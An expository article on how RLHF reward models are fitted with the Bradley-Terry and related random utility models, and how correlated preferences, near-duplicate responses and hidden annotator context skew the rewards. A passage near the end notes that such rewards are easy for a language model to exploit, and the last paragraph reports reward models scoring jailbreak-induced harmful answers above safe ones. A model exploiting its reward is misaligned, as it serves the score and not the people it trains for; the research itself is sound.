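# Random utility models as reward models in RLHF, and what breaks when preferences are correlated across options

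## How choices between responses become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It starts with a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers sample responses to the same prompt, usually two, and ask human annotators to choose the one they prefer. They then use a large collection of these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model too, but it outputs a single number instead of the next word. The developers then train the first model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

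The method relies on comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

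That annotator gave a preference but no score, and someone else might have chosen differently. Turning such answers into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Reward modelling borrowed its assumption from psychology and economics. The assumption includes a claim about how people's tastes for different responses relate to one another, which is often false for ordinary text.

### Random utility

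A random utility model supposes that each person assigns a utility to every option and chooses the option with the highest utility. Here the options are responses, and $U_i$ is the utility of response $i$. Each person draws a set of utilities $(U_1, \dots, U_n)$ from a common distribution and uses the same set to choose from any menu. Nobody observes the utilities. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) defines the learning problem as recovering their distribution from a record of menus and the option chosen from each. The mean utility of response $i$ is the average of $U_i$ over the population.

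The definition leaves open what the randomness stands for. It can stand for differences between people. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give each person a type, which might record whether they live in China or the United States, and which determines how much they value each message. All the randomness then lies in who answers. Randomness can also stand for one person's inconsistency. In the basic case of Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), a single observer repeatedly compares the same two weights or handwriting samples and does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the observer's impression of each sample must fluctuate from one occasion to the next. He then extended this reasoning to a group of observers who each judge every pair once, and noted that for a group, a normal distribution of impressions becomes a real assumption. He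 thought it was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

The algebra is the same whether the randomness comes from differences between people or from each person's own inconsistency, but a score means something different in each case. Suppose 60% of answers favour response A over response B. That percentage alone can't distinguish the two cases. If six people in ten always prefer A, a model that learns to write A will always give the other four the response they like less. If instead everyone wavers and picks A six times in ten, the same model gives nobody a response they consistently like less.

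### The logit, Bradley-Terry and probit models

A formula for the choice probabilities requires a distribution for the random utilities. In the standard model, each utility is a fixed reward plus noise, $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Its density is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and a draw falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

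The probability that response $i$ comes out on top then has a closed form. Response $i$ wins if its utility takes some value $u$ and every other utility falls below $u$. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and one adds up over all values of $u$:

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_i)} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_i)}\right) \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(u-r_j)}\right) du .$$

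The factors in front of the product are the density of $U_i$ at $u$. Each factor inside it is the probability that $U_j$ is smaller than $u$. Now write $S = \sum_j e^{r_j}$, with the sum running over every response on the menu, $i$ included. The exponents combine, and the integrand shrinks to $e^{r_i} e^{-u} \exp(-S e^{-u})$. Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ gives

$$P(i) = e^{r_i} \int_0^{\infty} e^{-St}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} .$$

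This is the logit model, and the expression on the right is the softmax of the rewards. Three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 receive about 67%, 24% and 9% of the choices.

With only two responses on the menu, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. The odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, then under the model they must prefer A to C by six to one, or about 86% of the time. A standard Gumbel draw averages about 0.577, so the mean utility of response $i$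 is $r_i + 0.577$. Because this constant is the same for every response, a difference in reward is a difference in mean utility.

The main alternative replaces Gumbel noise with normal noise. In the correlated probit model the utilities follow a joint normal distribution with a vector of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal entries say how much people differ over each response and whose other entries say how the utilities of two responses move together. For a pair the model gives

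$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}} \right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. For larger menus there is in general no closed form, and a computer has to evaluate or simulate the integral. The softmax costs almost nothing to compute, which helps to explain why the logit model spread.

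### What choices cannot determine

A choice depends only on which response has the highest utility. Adding 5 to all of a person's utilities, or doubling them, leaves the choice unchanged, so no amount of choice data can determine the utilities' zero point or unit. The logit model sets the unit by convention, measuring rewards against Gumbel noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28, but leaves the zero point free. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so a unique solution requires a normalization. A reward of 3.2 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

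Choices also stay the same if each person's utilities shift by a different amount, even a random one, as long as all of that person's utilities shift equally. Thurstone described an observer who, in an unusually generous mood, sees a little more merit in both of two handwriting samples. Such moods would make the samples' utilities positively correlated, but the correlation would not show up in the observer's choices because each mood raises both utilities by the same amount.

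For this reason, a correlation between two utilities has no meaning on its own. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues remove the ambiguity in the probit model by subtracting each person's average utility over all the options and fixing the total variance. If three utilities are independent and have equal variance, the subtraction gives every pair a correlation of −0.5, because three numbers that sum to zero cannot all be high. A correlation of zero after the subtraction would therefore mean that two of the three utilities move together more than independent ones would. In the probit model, the covariance matrix affects choices only through the spread of the differences $U_i - U_j$. A correlation between two options' utilities matters when it makes the difference between them vary less, or more, from person to person than the differences between other options do.

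### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit model, the ratio of two choice probabilities is $P(i)/P(j) = e^{r_i - r_j}$, because the sum in their shared denominator cancels. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on which other options are available. This property is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If twice as many people choose A as B when those are the only options, then under this model twice as many must still choose A as B when C, D and E are added.

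Conversely, if all choice probabilities are positive and satisfy IIA, they must follow the logit formula, even without assuming Gumbel noise. We can take any option as a reference with reward zero and define the reward $r_i$ of every other option as the logarithm of its odds against the reference. Under IIA, adding options to the menu doesn't change these odds, so the choice probabilities on any menu are proportional to $e^{r_i}$. Since they sum to one, they are the softmax of the rewards.

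Independent utilities do not guarantee IIA, which is a condition on choice shares. Take three responses with independent normal utilities of variance 1, one with mean 1 and two with mean 0. Against a single rival, the better response wins 76% of the time, a ratio of 3.17 to one. Against both rivals, it wins 63% of the time and each rival wins 18%, so the ratio rises to 3.46 to one. The violation of IIA is small with independent normal noise, but it can be large when utilities are correlated.

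In a classic example, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues credit to the economist Gerard Debreu, commuters split evenly between a blue bus and a red bus. A second company then starts to run red buses on the same route. Commuters who compare any two of the three options split evenly, so the logit model must give all three the same reward. It therefore predicts that each carries one third of the passengers, which gives the red buses two thirds in total.

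But no one likes the blue bus any less than before. If the two red buses are equivalent to riders, the half of commuters who preferred red will split evenly between the two red companies, and the other half will stay on the blue bus. The true shares are one half for blue and one quarter for each red company. The ratio of blue to the original red rises from 1:1 to 2:1 when the new company arrives, which IIA forbids.

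What the logit model leaves out is that the utilities of the red buses are correlated. Two options have correlated utilities when the utilities rise and fall together from one person to the next, or when one rises as the other falls. A commuter who values one red bus highly values the other highly too. The probit model can express this, and the bus example is simple enough to solve. Give all three buses mean utility 0 and variance 1, let the blue bus be independent of the others, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the red ones. The blue bus wins when $U_\text{blue} - U_\text{red A}$ and $U_\text{blue} - U_\text{red B}$ are both positive. Each difference has variance 2 and their covariance is $1 + \rho$, so the correlation between them is $(1+\rho)/2$. A standard result for two normal variables with mean zero then gives

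$$P(\text{blue}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi} \arcsin\!\left( \frac{1 + \rho}{2} \right).$$

| Correlation between the red buses | Blue bus | Each red bus |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

At a correlation of zero, the probit model agrees with the logit model. As the red buses become more alike, the blue bus's share rises back to half. In the first row, commuters who dislike one red bus like the other, so a commuter nearly always finds a red bus to like, and the blue bus gets fewer passengers than the logit model predicts. At every correlation, each pair of buses splits commuters 50–50.

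Xu and colleagues adapt the example to language. The prompt asks for a guess at a person's favourite pet, and the possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so "dog" and "cat" receive equal rewards, and the logit model correctly predicts an even split between those two. When "feline" is added, it predicts a third each, which would require a third of dog lovers to stop choosing "dog" because a synonym for "cat" was available. Xu and colleagues instead model two types of people, each of whom gets a utility of 1 from any response that names their favourite animal and 0 from any other. Dog lovers still choose "dog" and cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares are one half, one quarter and one quarter. The utilities of "cat" and "feline" are perfectly correlated, and both are perfectly negatively correlated with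 that of "dog".

A sentence has far more paraphrases than a bus route has competitors. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text violate IIA because any message has others that are virtually equivalent. If people chose among "dog" and ten ways of saying "cat", all with equal reward, the logit model would predict that only one in eleven would choose "dog", even if half the population preferred it. Annotators who compare two responses at a time never see so many options at once, and correlation causes a subtler problem in their comparisons.

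The logit model has another problem, unrelated to menus. If utilities are correlated, learning that someone likes one response helps predict what else they will like. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that the logit model cannot use this information, because it assigns a response nobody has yet asked about the same average utility whatever preferences the person has already revealed.

### From handwriting to language models

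Correlation was in the theory from the start. The law that Thurstone proposed in 1927 says that the distance between two items on a psychological scale is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12} \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2 r \sigma_1 \sigma_2},$$

where $x_{12}$ converts the share of judgements favouring item 1 into units of the normal distribution, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions of the two items fluctuate, and $r$ is the correlation between those fluctuations. It is the probit formula for a pair, solved for the difference in means. Thurstone saw at once that a separate $r$ for every pair made the problem "insoluble", because each new comparison brought a new unknown along with it. He first assumed one $r$ for the whole series, which makes five items the smallest set that can be scaled: ten comparisons against nine unknowns. Then, in his third case, he set $r$ to zero. A generous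 mood pushes the correlation up, he reasoned, while contrast between two specimens seen side by side pushes it down, and for complicated things like handwriting he judged the remainder slight. His fifth and simplest case also makes all the fluctuations equal, and the law shrinks to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\, x_{12}$.

Assuming zero correlation changes the estimated distance between options. If 76% of judges prefer one essay to another and both $\sigma$s equal 1, the distance between the essays is 1.0 with $r = 0$ and 0.7 with $r = 0.5$. Thurstone's argument for zero concerns a single act of judgement, so it does not address the correlation that arises in a group because people who like one thing tend to like similar things. A year later, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* again stated the law with its correlation term, then applied the simplest case to a group of people, on a subject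 where shared likes and dislikes are easy to imagine.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula, for menus of any size, from the axiom that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities stays fixed whatever other options are on the menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat his rule and the logit model as the same. Debreu raised his objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the finding that Thurstone's simplest case yields Luce's axiom when independent Gumbel noise replaces the normal. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise does this for choices among three options, but that several distributions do for pairs, so pairwise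 choices are weak evidence about the noise behind them.

By then the model was used most in economics. Daniel McFadden developed the multinomial logit for consumer choice in the 1970s, and according to *Probabilising the consumer*, other researchers soon adopted it for many kinds of consumer decisions. Transport planning and marketing became standard applications.

The model entered RLHF through work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They added up the reward over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, citing Bradley and Terry as well as Luce. They compared the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts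 who will win. About an hour of human time was enough to teach an agent new behaviours such as a backflip.

They rescaled the learned rewards to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. This assumption keeps predicted preferences between 5% and 95%. They made no adjustment for correlation between clips. The same formula is now used for text. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model the backbone of reward modelling and reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected response.

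## Fitting the standard reward model

Each choice between two responses becomes one training record, which holds the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Developers pool the records from all their annotators. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 33,000 training prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose recipe became standard.

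Developers build the network by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that has a single output. The network converts the prompt and response together into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$. These are often its internal state at the final token, and in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model there are 4,096 of them. The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward $r(x,y)$.

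### The loss and its gradient

Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model. One record contributes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, the loss for that comparison is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

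Let $p = \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ be the probability that the current rewards give to the choice the annotator made. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r(x,y^+)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r(x,y^-)} = 1-p .$$

A training step therefore pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down with equal force. That force is one minus the probability the model gave to the choice, so it is 0.12 for a choice given 88% and 0.88 for one given 12%. All responses share the same weights, so the rewards of similar texts move too. If developers trained only the last layer, the procedure would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

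### A fit by hand

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, 30 times per pair, and each response's score is a free parameter instead of being computed from its text. A beats B by 18 to 12, A beats C by 26 to 4, and B beats C by 18 to 12. In total, A has 44 wins, B has 30, and C has 16.

Summed over all 90 comparisons, the gradient for each response's score is its actual wins minus the wins that the current scores imply. Each step changes the score in proportion to this difference. When all scores are zero, every pair is even and each response is expected to win 30 times, so the gradient is +14 for A, 0 for B and −14 for C. A step of 0.05 times the gradient moves the scores to 0.7, 0 and −0.7, which imply 44.1, 30 and 15.9 wins. These scores are close to the exact solution of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, 0 and −0.693.

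| Comparison | Recorded choices | Choices implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18–12 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 26–4 | 24–6 |
| B against C | 18–12 | 20–10 |
| Total wins of A, B, C | 44, 30, 16 | 44, 30, 16 |

The fitted model reproduces each option's total wins but does not match the observed split for any pair. It cannot match them all because it assumes that odds multiply. A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 3 to 2, so A should beat C by 9 to 4, far less than the observed 26 to 4.

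If each response has its own free score and one response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so there is no finite solution. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. In real preference data, nearly every response would need this penalty. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in about 26,000. A response in a preference dataset typically appears once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ free scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. Reward modelling works with so few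 comparisons only because the network computes scores from features that many responses share.

### From rewards to a new language model

With the reward model fixed, developers train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the language model under training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, and $\pi_0$ is the base model from which it started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses that $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how much that separation costs.

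In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization samples responses, scores them and adjusts the language model a little at a time. If it could solve the problem exactly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the base model writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, training it on the rewards from the fit above changes these shares to 42%, 32% and 26% with $\beta = 1$, and to 91%, 8% and 1% with $\beta = 0.25$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the language model.

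Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It solves the last formula for $r$, substitutes the result into the pairwise loss and trains the language model directly on that loss. This is still maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, so any problems with that assumption also affect DPO.

### What theory promises if Bradley-Terry is true

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the estimation error under strong assumptions. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features that are known and fixed in advance, with weights $\theta^\star$ that sum to zero. No feature vector is longer than $L$, and the weight vector is no longer than $B$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights $\hat\theta$ fitted to $n$ comparisons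 satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\lambda$ is a small positive number, which can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the outer products of the feature differences in the data. With $\lambda = 0$, the square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the reward gap, taken over the pairs that annotators compared.

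The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound is worse when rewards can lie far apart, because the factor $\gamma$ falls from 0.20 at $LB = 1$ to 0.0066 at $LB = 5$, which raises the bound about thirtyfold. When comparisons are nearly unanimous, the reward gap is clearly large, but its size is hard to estimate. The information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a comparison with a 95–5 split provides about a fifth as much information as one with an even split.

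Real reward models also learn their features. For a small neural network on top of fixed text embeddings, Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error in predicted choice probabilities. The bound falls roughly as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, the exponent is close to zero, so the bound barely shrinks as data accumulate. It shows that the method is consistent, but it can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice.

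### Coverage

The bound measures error only on the kinds of pairs that annotators saw. With free scores, the data determine the gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, the gap between the groups is undetermined, however many comparisons there are. Adding comparisons of B with C connects the groups, and the gap between A and D is then the sum of three estimated gaps. The variances of these estimates add, so with 100 comparisons per link and evenly matched responses, each estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2 and the gap between A and D has one of about 0.35.

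Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so preference datasets contain few comparisons between responses to different prompts. Only shared features connect one prompt with another.

Poor coverage matters more once a language model is trained to maximize the reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, for every sample size above one. This happens even though the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the fit obeys the error bound, because maximizing the fitted reward also favors responses whose scores are high only because the data contain little information about them. They propose ranking policies by a pessimistic estimate, the lowest value compatible with the data, which makes the loss shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They see the KL penalty as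 a rough substitute, since it keeps the language model near responses that the data cover.

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) find the same square-root rate for the KL-penalized procedure, multiplied by a coverage factor and with an extra term for the penalty. When no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward, they also find a constant error that more comparisons do not remove.

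### What the fit returns when the model is false

Nika and colleagues still assume that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model for some reward. Without that assumption, there may be no true reward to recover. The procedure still returns numbers, and the likelihood equations show what those numbers are.

Fix a prompt with $m$ responses, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, that data are unlimited and that every response has a free score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

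$$\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

This is the rule from the fit by hand, that actual wins equal implied wins. If we add $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, the sum on the right runs over all $m$ responses, because $\tfrac{1}{2} = \sigma(r_i - r_i)$. The right-hand side then equals $f(r_i)$, where $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$. $f$ is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its left-hand side is larger, that is, when it wins a larger share of its comparisons overall. Voting theorists call the left-hand total the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century rule that ranks candidates by it.

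Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, though these early writers assumed the model was true. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF and applied it to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the annotator is.

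The fit uses nothing about the choices except each option's total wins. In the earlier example, suppose instead that A had tied with B and beaten C by 29 to 1, and that B had tied with C. The totals would still be 44, 30 and 16, so the rewards would be the same, and the model would still predict that two thirds of people prefer A to B.

The order of the fitted rewards can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses B, A, C and 40% rank them A, C, B. A beats B only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its win share is 70%. B beats each rival 60% of the time, so its win share is 60%. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C, which imply that 58% prefer A to B when only 40% do. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. That description fits this case because nobody ranks A last, while 40%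 rank B last.

A routine step in data cleaning can reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Responses are then ranked by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. B wins both its contests, so it would come first.

Win shares also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the answer includes the grant and 20% gain ten. Including the grant raises mean utility by 1.2, but the answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons. If these are the only two answers compared,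 that answer's fitted reward is 1.39 lower than the other's. If users had given numerical ratings that reflected their utilities, least-squares regression would have recovered the mean.

The theorem is exact only in its idealized setting. A network with shared features can't set each response's score independently, and if some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the win share becomes an average weighted towards the rivals that appear more often. Win shares also depend on how utilities are correlated, so correlation can change the order of rewards even when mean utilities stay the same.

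### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry probabilities need not be accurate. A common way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same response, so they require only order consistency, meaning that the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. A plain classifier can meet this requirement. It takes each response separately and predicts whether that response won its comparison, and the log-odds of a win serve as the reward.

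Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs, using three small open language models, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to simulate the annotator. The probability that the higher-scoring response was labelled as preferred grew with the gap in scores, so between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They fitted Bradley-Terry networks and two kinds of classifier to between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, then used each fitted model to pick the best of 500 responses and evaluated the pick by the simulated annotator's score.

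Classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry models overall, and their performance fell less as labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the rewards, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar.

These runs provide little evidence about disagreement between people. The simulated annotator had one fixed reward and made logistic errors, so Bradley-Terry was true by construction. When 60% of people rank B first and 40% rank A first, there is no single true order for a reward model to preserve.

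Some uses of a reward also depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, not just their order. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine if the rule that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities is unknown, even with only two candidate rules. Gap sizes matter because a policy's value is its average reward. Suppose one policy always produces a middling response, and another produces the best response half the time and the worst half the time. The ranking of the three responses doesn't determine which policy is better. The KL-penalized step also depends on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward keeps the order but has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

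### Whether developers still use this loss

The developers of leading commercial models have not published their full training processes, so the evidence comes from open recipes and researchers' accounts. According to Lambert's textbook, learned preferences are still used but are no longer central. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relies mainly on such checks, and its last training stage combines them with reward models trained on general preferences.

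Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, some researchers now replace the single score with a rubric, a written list of criteria for the prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) still presents the Bradley-Terry loss as the basis of pairwise reward training, but criticizes the resulting reward as opaque and easy for a language model to exploit. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to judge two responses by it. Training rewards both models when the judge's verdict matches the recorded preference. This objective doesn't use a difference between two scores, but it still needs a dataset of pairwise choices.

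## What correlation does to a Bradley-Terry reward

In the correlated probit model, the share of people who prefer one response to another is $\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in mean utility and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If both utilities have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, then $\sigma = \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which shrinks as the correlation rises, so the same gap in mean utility produces a larger majority. In a Bradley-Terry model fit to that pair alone, the reward gap is the log-odds of this share. The table uses a gap of 0.3 in mean utility.

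| Correlation | Share preferring the better response | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 4.06 |

The average person gains the same amount in every row, yet the reward gap at a correlation of 0.95 is more than four times the gap for independent utilities. Correcting a spelling mistake is a typical high-correlation case, because it matters little but nearly everyone who notices prefers the corrected text. Two answers that take opposite sides of a dispute have low correlation, so one may be much better on average and still win only a narrow majority. A Bradley-Terry reward gap therefore depends on both how much people gain and how widely they agree.

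Correlation would do little harm if every pair had the same correlation and every utility the same variance, because all the denominators would be equal and the rewards would keep the order of the mean utilities. The order can change when some pairs are much more correlated than others, as they are whenever a dataset contains near-duplicates.

### A near-duplicate that overtakes a better response

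Take three responses whose utilities all have variance 1. Response A has mean utility 0. Its near-duplicate A′ has mean utility 0.3 and a correlation of 0.95 with A. Response B has mean utility 0.5 and is independent of both. The probit formula gives these shares:

| | Against A | Against A′ | Against B | Total win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 17% | 36% | 0.53 |
| A′ | 83% | – | 44% | 1.27 |
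| B | 64% | 56% | – | 1.19 |

B has the highest mean utility, and most people prefer it to either alternative. But when annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank options by total win share, and A′ has a larger total than B. Solving the likelihood equations gives rewards of 0 for A, 1.07 for A′ and 0.96 for B. The fitted model implies that 53% of people prefer A′ to B, when only 44% do. A language model trained to maximize this reward would learn to write A′.

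A′ leads because it beats A so often. If the two were independent, A′ would beat A 58% of the time and its total would be 1.03, well behind B. A′ overtakes B once the correlation between A and A′ passes about 0.90.

However, small annotator errors can undo the reversal. Suppose annotators also misjudge each response, with independent errors of variance 0.06, whose standard deviation is about a quarter of the spread in taste. The split between the near-duplicates then narrows to 74–26, and B moves back ahead, 1.189 to 1.184. Careless or hurried annotation would therefore hide the effect, at least with these numbers.

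The fitted rewards also depend on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compared A with A′, the fitted rewards would be 0 for A, 0.34 for A′ and 0.57 for B, almost exactly in proportion to the mean utilities. Developers who sample two responses to a prompt from the same language model can easily pair near-duplicates.

### Hidden differences between annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses correctly, by mean utility, if the deviations of the responses' utilities from their means are independent and all have the same distribution. (They also need a mild condition that rules out odd distributions.) Under these conditions, the probability that one response is preferred to another is the same increasing function of the gap in their means for every pair. Near-duplicate responses don't meet these conditions because their deviations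 are not independent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can be wrong even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher mean utility. A, A′ and B are an example.

Another of their results helps explain why. A response's win share equals its average percentile across people's rankings of all the responses. Percentiles ignore how strongly a person prefers one response to another. A′ gains a full place from someone who finds it very slightly better than A, just as B gains one from someone who likes it far more than A′.

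No other fitting method can always repair this from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no algorithm recovers the order of mean utilities for every population from pairwise choices alone. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the error in the gaps between mean utilities can be arbitrarily large, even with two types of annotator and two responses. In its construction, each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal rewards. In one population, everyone values the second response 0.69 more than the first. In another, half the people value it 6.91 more and the other half 0.69 less. Both populations choose the first response exactly one time in three, but the average gap is 0.69 in one and 3.11 in the other.

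Anthropic's annotators judged half the comparisons in one dataset by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the instruction behind each choice, so this difference is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one. This happened for 52% of prompts after training on the helpfulness data, 4% after training on the harmlessness data and 25% after training on both. These results are stronger evidence than a simulation because the choices came from people. But they don't isolate the effect of correlation, because the two instructions would pull the reward in different directions even without it.

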